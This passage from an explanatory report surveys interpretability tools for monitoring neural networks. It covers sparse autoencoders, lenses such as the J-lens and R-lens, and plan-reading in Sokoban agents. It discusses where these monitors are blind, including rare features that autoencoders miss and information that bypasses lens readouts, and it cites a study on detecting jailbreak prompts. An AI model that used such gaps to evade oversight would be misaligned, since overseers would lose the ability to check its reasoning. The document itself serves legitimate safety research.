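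The code can also change from layer to layer. If later layers rotated every direction in the parcel example by 120 degrees, "torn label" would end up where "wet box" used to be, and an inspector using the old dictionary would confidently report a wet box. In real transformers, the code changes less abruptly because of the residual stream. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple linear formula could predict a large part of a later layer's activation from an earlier layer's, though less accurately as the layers got further apart.

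Researchers usually build a separate dictionary for each layer, but these dictionaries repeat much of the same information. Replacing the activations at several layers with versions rebuilt from the dictionaries can also have effects that tests of single layers do not predict. To partly address these problems, Poduval and colleagues built each later dictionary only from what the earlier layer could not predict. They tested the method in Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, by replacing the activations at four layers one after another in a single run. When each layer could use 160 or 320 active features, the method preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary dictionaries did, although it reproduced the activations less accurately. With very few active features, it preserved the predictions less well than ordinary dictionaries.

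A transformer also has a separate activation for every token, so the inspector must decide which one to read. A postcode may take up several tokens, and the network could represent it at the last of them, at a later punctuation mark or partly at each. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for signs that a user wanted to do harm. They found that taking the highest reading at any token generally worked best, and that reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Relying on one token's reading suits a property that shows up strongly somewhere, but it could miss a result that becomes clear only when the inspector combines two positions.

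Even with a perfect dictionary, the inspector would not know what the state should have been. A postcode misread as "BS1" may produce the same activation as the postcode of a parcel that really is going to Bristol, so the inspector still has to compare the activation with the label or the customer's order.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main attempt to undo superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to give a reconstruction x̂. The basic version, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, minimises the average of

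‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, which controls how strongly training favours short descriptions. Many newer versions limit the number of active features directly. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps only the k strongest.

With the colours from earlier, dark red and salmon both reconstruct (⅓, 0) perfectly, so the reconstruction error is zero for each. The strengths add up to ⅓ for dark red and 7/3 for salmon, so the penalty favours dark red. This is usually the right choice, but when the colour is salmon it is wrong, and the reconstruction error is still zero. The penalty can also favour merging features that often occur together, because "storm damage" adds λ to the penalty, while "torn label" and "wet box" together add 2λ.

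Sparse autoencoders have recovered many features that people recognise. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers later applied the method to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which a single feature identified a linguistic property more accurately than a benchmark's official labels did.

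But the reconstructions leave out a lot. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activation, so it is not just random noise. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, call the linearly predictable part of this error "dark matter". They attribute the problem partly to training on very broad text, which uses up the autoencoder's features on common, generic patterns, and found that training only on medical text improved reconstruction. Training on a single subject may therefore help an inspector who already knows which subject the network's mistake concerns.

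An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A feature involved in an unusual failure may be rare, so an autoencoder may miss the feature needed to find the error.

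They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how easily people or programs could interpret the features (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses, though the result does not show that trained features are meaningless.

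Another test is whether two training runs find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that runs differing only in their random starting point shared 30% of their features. They concluded that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of what the model uses.

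Later results are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders of about 16,000 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the runs divided the same information differently. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a feature with little average effect could still matter in a rare failure.

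In two models that turn text into vectors, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. Earlier studies had shown that a broad feature in a small dictionary could split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases where the broad feature returned alongside the narrow ones as the dictionary grew further.

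### A test on a practical task

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful better than simpler methods, so they tried detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), and tested them on prompts from other sources with jailbreaks not seen in training. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to cope better with the change than one that used the whole activation.

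Instead, a linear probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, so the reconstruction had lost information relevant to the task.

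The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and a detector could have learned that difference instead of the intent. The team still gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, reported that combining sparse autoencoders with simpler methods did not consistently improve on the simpler methods alone. It also found that simple methods could detect spurious patterns in data about as well as the autoencoders could.

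One possible explanation for these results, noted by Smith and colleagues, is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. *Position* (2025) replies that the negative results concern concepts researchers already knew to look for, whereas autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown ones. Discovering unknown concepts is relevant to finding errors, because an engineer often does not know what has gone wrong. But a tool that suggests possible causes needs to detect rare ones, and the tests on artificial data show that autoencoders often miss rare features.

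Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures on new data. They trained autoencoders on some combinations of features, and the autoencoders failed when tested on others. For example, they trained on features 1 and 2 together and 2 and 3 together, then tested on 1 and 3 together. Searching for the best feature strengths for each input did not close the gap in performance when the search used the autoencoder's dictionary, the set of directions it had learned. The same search was almost perfect with the true dictionary, which nobody has for a real model. The difference between the two searches suggests that the learned directions are the main problem.

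One way to learn better directions is to use the slower search throughout training. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a search on each input and added a penalty against near-duplicate features. Their method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including ones with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and very uneven frequencies. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries agreed between runs 17.6% more than the average for six kinds of autoencoder. Agreement does not prove a dictionary is correct, but in the artificial tests the methods that agreed more between runs also tended to recover more of the true features. These results weaken the case that the earlier failures are unavoidable, but they do not yet show that an engineer can use such a dictionary to find an error.

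### Whether distributed states are unreadable in principle

Some information can be read from a distributed state. The probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect even though the property was spread across the whole activation. More generally, later layers work only from the activations they receive, so an inspector with a copy of those layers could at least test which differences between activations change the answer.

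When superposition erases information from a state, the layers that depend on that state lose the information too. In the two-unit example, the robot would mistakenly treat a parcel with all three problems as an ordinary parcel. An inspector could discover this error only by looking outside the state, such as at an earlier layer or the parcel itself.

The practical difficulty is often knowing what to look for. Smith and colleagues knew they were looking for harmful intent and had thousands of labelled examples. An engineer investigating a misdelivered parcel may not know whether to look for a misread digit, a wrong route or something nobody has named. Testing many features helps only if the right one is among them. A probe can also pick up information that the network does not use.

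Knowing when the reading is complete is equally hard. PLANEX could list every condition that the rest of its plan needed, so its check was complete once it had tested each one. A network has no such list. A sparse autoencoder produces something like one, but the GPT-4 result shows that what it leaves out can greatly affect the model's predictions. If the inspector finds nothing wrong among the recovered features, the error may still be in the part that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

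## What is known about early layers and how far it helps monitoring

If a parcel robot misreads a label, the mistake enters its network near the input, so the early layers, roughly the first third, look like a good place to catch it. Researchers have described the early layers of one image network almost neuron by neuron. The early layers of language models have been much harder to read, and the best-known recent tool for reading a language model's activations works mainly in the middle layers.

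### Early neurons in an image network

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series of articles called "Circuits" about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs by the objects in them. Many neurons in its first layer respond to an edge at a particular angle or to one colour next to another. A few layers further on, a family of neurons responds to curves, with each neuron responding most strongly to curves that face a particular way.

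Several independent checks can support a claim such as "this neuron detects curves that bulge upwards":

- Feature visualisation starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. If the claim is right, an upward curve should emerge.
- Researchers can draw artificial curves and rotate them a few degrees at a time. The activation should peak when the curve points up and fall away steadily on either side.
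- They can read the weights coming into the neuron. A curve detector should have positive weights from detectors of short lines that lie along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of lines that cut across it.

Feature visualisation alone shows one thing that excites the neuron, but the neuron might respond to other things too. The rotation test measures its response to curves at every orientation, and the weights show how the neuron produces that response. Olah's group later built some artificial curve detectors by setting their weights by hand, and these behaved much like the learned ones.

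Early vision was easier to interpret for three reasons. A first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 reads a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so an inspector can display its 147 weights as a small colour picture. The features form families that vary smoothly, so an inspector can draw test images for the whole range. Edges and curves also appear in almost every photograph, so storing them in superposition has less benefit. In a later layer of InceptionV1, the group found a neuron that was harder to interpret because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

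Readable neurons in the early layers could help an engineer diagnose the parcel robot's errors. If its camera network classified a 3 as an 8, the engineer might find that the detectors for left-facing curves had responded to a smudge.

### Compound words in language models

A language model often has to combine tokens before they mean much. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to guess from "social" and "security" separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for the neurons that recognise such combinations.

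Their method, sparse probing, trains a probe to detect a feature using at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron carries most of the information needed. They chose 21 compound words and looked for neurons that responded to the whole compound but not to either word in other phrases, so a neuron for "social security" should not respond to "social club" or "airport security".

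For each compound, many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant".

The usual shortcut, looking at the examples that activate a neuron most, would have missed this. In a collection of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe", so an inspector might reasonably have labelled it a German neuron.

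Several polysemantic neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Some invented numbers show how this can work:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
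|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| social club | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrelated phrase A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated phrase B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Unrelated phrase C | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

No single neuron has its highest value for "social security", but a threshold of 9 on the sum detects it. This works because a token can complete only one two-token phrase at a time. If phrases A and B could both end at the same token, the sum would be 14 and the detector would give a false alarm.

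A neuron can respond to a pair of words but not to either word alone if it has large incoming weights and a negative bias (a fixed number added to its input). Suppose "social" and "security" each contribute 5 and the bias is −7. Both words together give 3, while either word alone gives −2, which the neuron turns into roughly zero. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's incoming weights by its bias and found this pattern most strongly in the early layers. They concluded that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. The weights are indirect evidence, because the link between this pattern and superposition comes from an idealised model.

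Deeper in the network, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to have one meaning, such as one that responded to the word "return" only in programs written in the language Go and another that responded to French text. In the 70-million-parameter model, fixing a French neuron at zero made predictions of French text about 8% worse and left other text almost unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it made predictions of French text only 0.2% worse, so even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on a large model's predictions. They stress that they could not rule out rare second meanings.

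### Why early language layers are harder to read than early vision

An inspector can test how a neuron responds to curves by rotating a curve through 360 degrees, which covers every case that matters. Phrases cannot be put in a similar order. "Social security", for example, is not halfway between two other phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a test on a few thousand phrases can miss most of what a neuron responds to.

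The first-layer weights are also less helpful in a language model than in an image network. An image network's weights can be viewed as a picture because neighbouring pixels are related, but tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so a language model's weights don't form one. Most compound words are also rare, which makes them suited to superposition, unlike edges, which are common in images.

An inspector can still detect a particular phrase. If an engineer already suspects that a model has processed "social security" incorrectly, the three neurons are enough to check whether it detected the compound. Searching the early neurons without a specific suspicion is still hard.

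### Lenses

Another approach uses the model's own vocabulary instead of naming neurons. A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce. It relies on the unembedding matrix, W_U, which converts a transformer's final vector into a score for every token.

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream before the final layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. It works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream. In earlier layers, directions may have different meanings than at the end, and the list of predicted tokens is often gibberish.

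The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by training a separate linear map for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. As a result, it predicts the answer well but is poor at showing the intermediate steps. For the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a useful readout would show "Mars" before "red", but the tuned lens tends to show "red" from the start.

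The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, dates from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and the outputs are those in the final layer at the same or a later token t′. The lens averages these tables:

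J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

The average E runs over the tokens t and t′ and over 1,000 ordinary passages of text. To read an activation h_ℓ, the inspector computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

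The averaging is meant to keep only a direction's general effect on the model's output. Suppose one direction raises the score for "Leeds" by 2 in every passage. Its average effect is 2, so "Leeds" appears in the readout. Another direction raises the score by 2 in a passage about where to send a parcel and lowers it by 2 in a passage about which city to rule out. Its average effect across the two is 0, so the readout omits "Leeds" even though the direction changes the score in both passages.

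Interventions suggest that the model uses what the J-lens reads. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

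The words the lens finds account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activation at any layer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the readout mathematically as an expectation over what the model will soon output. The readout can therefore miss information that the model uses but is unlikely to mention.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking line length, without any numbers appearing in the lens readout. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty tokens and the model answered 46. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part of the activations. The model then misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but still correctly reported that someone had inserted a French sentence. At least one kind of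 anomaly detection can evidently bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads.

### Readouts at different depths

For roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Coherent words appear from about 38% of the way through the model and continue to about 92%. In the last few layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. The three bands differ on several measures:

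| Measure | Early layers | About 38–92% of depth | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Same top word at neighbouring tokens | Near chance | Much more often | Falls back towards chance |
| Words active at once, above chance | Almost none | Typically about 25 | Not part of the measured plateau |

In one arithmetic example, the intermediate results appear in order in the middle band. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the larger Opus 4.5 model answers 49. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 are all absent from the readout for about the first third of the layers. At around 71% of depth, 21 reaches the top of the list. 42 follows about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. If 43 appeared after 21 instead, an engineer would probably know to examine the multiplication step.

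Some readouts in the middle band relate directly to errors. When Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug, the lens picked up words indicating that the model had detected it. An experimental extension that produces phrases instead of single words read "TypeError: dictionary changed" from Haiku 4.5 at a point where the model's next output was an ordinary line of code. The phrase names the error the code would cause when run.

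In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the readout. The model's text gave no such sign, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the rejected option. "BUT" was specific to these conflicts with the model's own preferences. After a false statement of fact, the readout contained words such as "false" and "despite", and the model almost always corrected itself or stopped.

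*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of readout into a measure of doubt. The researchers used the J-lens to find directions for words expressing ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, then subtracted the directions for words expressing certainty. The resulting measure shows which kind of doubt is present at each token of a model's reasoning. Pushing the activations along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, which suggests that the directions affect behaviour.

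### Whether the early layers are empty or the lens is at fault

The noise in the early layers may mean that they contain nothing the model could put into words, or that they contain information in a form the J-lens cannot read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did not determine which explanation is correct.

One of their experiments suggests that something does change at about 38% of depth. They fed Sonnet 4.5 artificial inputs that mixed the vectors for two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. A fault in the J-lens cannot explain this result, because the measurement did not use it. But the experiment shows only when the model settles on an interpretation,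 not whether the early layers contain readable words. When the input was unambiguous, the J-lens picked up the country names within a few layers.

The vocabulary may be part of the problem, since the J-lens has one direction per token and can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Early layers appear to specialise in joining tokens into longer units, which often have no single-token name. A variant called the template lens, built from about 12,700 common words, can detect longer words such as "photosynthesis" in the middle layers. In early layers, however, it sometimes shows the eventual answer instead, as the tuned lens does.

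In August 2026, another group of researchers proposed the R-lens to read early layers better. They suspected that errors built up as the Jacobian was computed backwards through the network. Early layers are furthest from the output, so the computation for them passes through the most layers. If each of 60 layers exaggerated an effect by 5%, the effect would appear almost 19 times its true size.

The R-lens changes only this backward calculation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a published collection of lenses, confirms that the model's ordinary forward computation stays exactly the same. The main changes are:

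- The scale factor that the model uses to normalise its activations counts as a constant.
- Part of each neuron's response curve also counts as a constant, which makes the neuron behave like a simple multiplication.
- Where the model multiplies two numbers, each gets half the credit. For 3 × 4 = 12, ordinary derivatives multiplied by their inputs give each number a credit of 12, or 24 in total. The new rule gives each 6, and the total is 12.

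With these changes, words appeared much earlier in several examples:

| Token where the lens was applied | Word found | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country it came from | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", in "The athlete Michael Jordan" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | against | Layer 4 | Never at this token |
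| "Verona" | Italy | Around layer 5 | Outside the top 1,000 |

An association between "sushi" and "Japan" might be present without affecting the answer, so the researchers also removed the directions they had found. On 30 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, removing the R-lens direction for that step generally reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, both across all layers and in the first half alone. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parts for each token) when the researchers removed directions from only the first half.

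The R-lens did not improve the reading of intermediate steps in the smallest model of each type tested. It helped in the other models, and it helped more in larger ones. Ordinary probes also identified the concepts in early layers, usually at an earlier layer than either lens did. These results are good evidence that the J-lens misses information in early layers, at least for familiar facts and misspellings, but they don't show how much other information those layers contain.

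### How reliable the lenses are

An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2, a 2019 model, failed. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. At the remaining layer, the two were effectively tied, ranking the right word one place apart at about 220th.

Part of this result was predictable. The main test measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three at this. They saw this as an advantage, because a lens that shows the answer early tends to hide the steps before it. In a second test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting words one to five places ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its formula explicitly includes effects on later tokens.

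The replication fitted its lenses on 30 passages and then on 150, while the original used 1,000. A shortage of data may not explain the failure, since ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. It is therefore sensible for engineers to test a lens on the model they want to monitor.

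The replication also produced a false success when the experimenter deleted all but the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix. The lens then seemed to win at seven of the 11 layers, but across 60 prompts its top choice was always one of nine tokens, all common filler such as commas and spaces. Because common tokens are often correct, a lens can score well without providing any information about the activation.

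Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a further version, the J++ lens. The original J-lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but they presented the work as preliminary.

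Filtering makes a readout easier to use but risks hiding errors, because a strange word in the list may be noise or may be the only trace of a strange mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists noisy readouts from early layers among the J-lens's main limitations.

### Using early layers as a monitor

Early layers are most promising for checking how a model has understood its input. The R-lens recovered "against" from "aganst", and it linked "Jordan" to basketball within a few layers. If a document were about the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan and "basketball" dominated the early readout, an inspector who knew whom the document was about could suspect that the model had identified the wrong person before it wrote anything.

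The mixed-country experiment suggests that a monitor on the early layers could also flag ambiguous inputs that a later one would miss. If an address is smudged, for example, the early layers might represent something between Leeds and Bristol, while the middle layers already represent only Bristol. However, the experiment did not test a monitor, and a real smudge may not resemble a neat mixture of two vectors.

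The evidence that early readouts can catch actual misreadings is weaker than the examples suggest. The R-lens tests on questions with an unstated intermediate step included only questions that the model could answer correctly. They therefore show that the lens can find the right intermediate step in a successful run, but not how often it finds the wrong one in a failed run. Early readouts also include close relatives of the input, such as "fifth" at the token "fourth", so a monitor that treated every mismatch as a misreading would raise many false alarms.

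The structure of a transformer limits how well early layers can detect a departure from a plan. Layer 10 can use results from layers 1 to 9, at the current token and at earlier ones. It cannot use anything that layer 50 computed, even at an earlier token, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot. At layer 50 it selects the Leeds van without writing this down, and a few tokens later it writes "Bristol". When the model processes "Bristol", layer 10 has no access to the choice made at layer 50, so it cannot detect the conflict, though layers above 50 can. An early layer might still show a feature of the input that makes mistakes more likely, such as an ambiguous address, but it would not be comparing "Bristol" with the plan.

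The readouts that look most like reactions to a departure come from deeper layers. In one experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the readout. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

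These words could be a sign that the model had registered its own lapse, but the researchers did not show that the lapse caused them, and the instruction alone might have produced them. The researchers counted the words only between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, so the experiment provides no evidence about earlier layers.

This limit no longer applies once the plan is in the text. If the model has written "take the parcel to the Leeds van" and later writes "Bristol", the early layers process both as input and so have access to both destinations. None of these experiments tested whether the early layers compare the two.

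## Recovering the plan that behaviour is to be compared with

When the parcel robot's network chooses a van without writing the choice down, a monitor has to recover the choice from the activations before comparing it with the robot's behaviour. Researchers have recovered plans most successfully in networks that play a puzzle game. In language models they have recovered smaller plans, such as the rhyme that will end a line of verse, but the tools they used also produce many false statements.

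### Unusual states and wrong states

A monitor without access to the plan can learn what a network's activations normally look like and flag the exceptions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parcels have an unusual label, and the robot sends 5 of these to the wrong van, along with 99 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. A monitor that flagged every unusual parcel would raise 100 alarms, 95 of them for parcels on the right van. It would also miss 99 of the 104 errors, because the network's activations can be ordinary even when the robot mistakes a Leeds parcel for a Bristol one.

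The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. To judge whether it is working as intended, the overseer needs a statement of the intention, which can come from the people who set the task, such as the customer who placed the order, or from the system's own plan.

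These two references catch different errors. If the robot chooses the Leeds van and then turns into the wrong bay, it has departed from its plan. If it chooses the Bristol van and drives there, it has followed its plan, and the mistake can be found only by checking the order. Reading the plan would help in both cases, because the monitor could compare the choice of van with the order before the robot moved.

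### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Nobody had given it a planning procedure or a model of how moves change the board.

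The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its layout follows the board, with 32 numbers for every square at each layer. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers would record two things about a square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. To get labels, the researchers let the network finish each game and looked up what it did next on every square. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. For a square with numbers g, the probe computes a score for each value k,

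score_k = w_k · g

and picks the highest. With five values and 32 numbers, the probe has only 160 weights, which leaves it little room to work out a plan by itself.

Many squares never have a box on them, so a probe could often be right by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, so they were reading something the network had worked out. Also giving the probes the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

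The decoded arrows form routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grow over the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network started with a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the network eventually did.

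The decoded plans often contained mistakes, mostly in the player's walking route, and the network almost always corrected them later. Bush and colleagues suspect that the mistakes were intermediate steps in the planning. A monitor that compared the player's moves with an early version of the plan would report a departure whenever the network improved it.

### Editing the Sokoban plan

To find out whether the network uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues tested whether changing it changed the moves. To make a square read as value k, they added the probe's own vector for k:

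g′ = g + w_k

If each square had only two numbers, the vectors for "right" and "down" might be (2, 0) and (0, 2). A square with the numbers (0.5, 1) scores 1 for right and 2 for down, so the probe's output is "down". Adding the vector for "right" gives (2.5, 1), which scores 5 for right and 2 for down, so the output changes to "right". If the network uses the same information, the player should go right too.

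The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which the player could push one box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the network took the short option. They marked the squares on the short option as "never", put an arrow at the start of the long one and counted how often the network solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size:

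| Layer edited | Player takes long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded arrows therefore influence what the player does, over whole games as well as single moves.

Another 200 levels show why a monitor needs to know the task as well as the plan. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target seals the corridor. The network solved none of these levels when it had to move immediately. In similar levels, the decoded plan was to make that push, so a monitor comparing the moves with the plan would have found no error.

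With extra time to plan, the network solved the vast majority of these levels. It could also solve levels without the extra time if the researchers wrote the missing step into its plan, which is a small example of repair in place. The best layer for the edit depended on the edit's content. At layer 2, an arrow leading the player into the corridor worked well, but an arrow moving the box out of the way did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the player arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts within its plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

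When the researchers opened a shorter route by removing a wall during a game, the network changed its plan to take the new route in some levels and kept to the old route in others.

### Plans in single channels

In a separately trained network of the same design, the plan could be read without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In some channels, a high number at a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction. They found that 59 channels carried part of the plan and 16 held other information, such as the next move or the positions of the targets. They could not interpret the remaining 21. This encoding of the plan is close to a local code, although several channels represent each direction.

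The network depends on these channels for long-term planning. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Editing the channels also gave better control than editing with probes. In a test on 10,000 moves, edits to the box channels produced the chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. For the player's path, the figures were 53.2% for channels and 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues say the player channels scored lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

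The channels also hold information that Bush and colleagues' probes leave out. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, and an arrow for the next push shows only the first crossing. The network stores the second crossing in a long-term channel and activates the matching short-term channel once the first box has left the square. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later ones.

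Plans are unusually easy to recover in Sokoban because each square has its own place in the network, a plan can only consist of a few kinds of move, and the labels come from the finished game. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent in a less structured environment would learn to plan in this way.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

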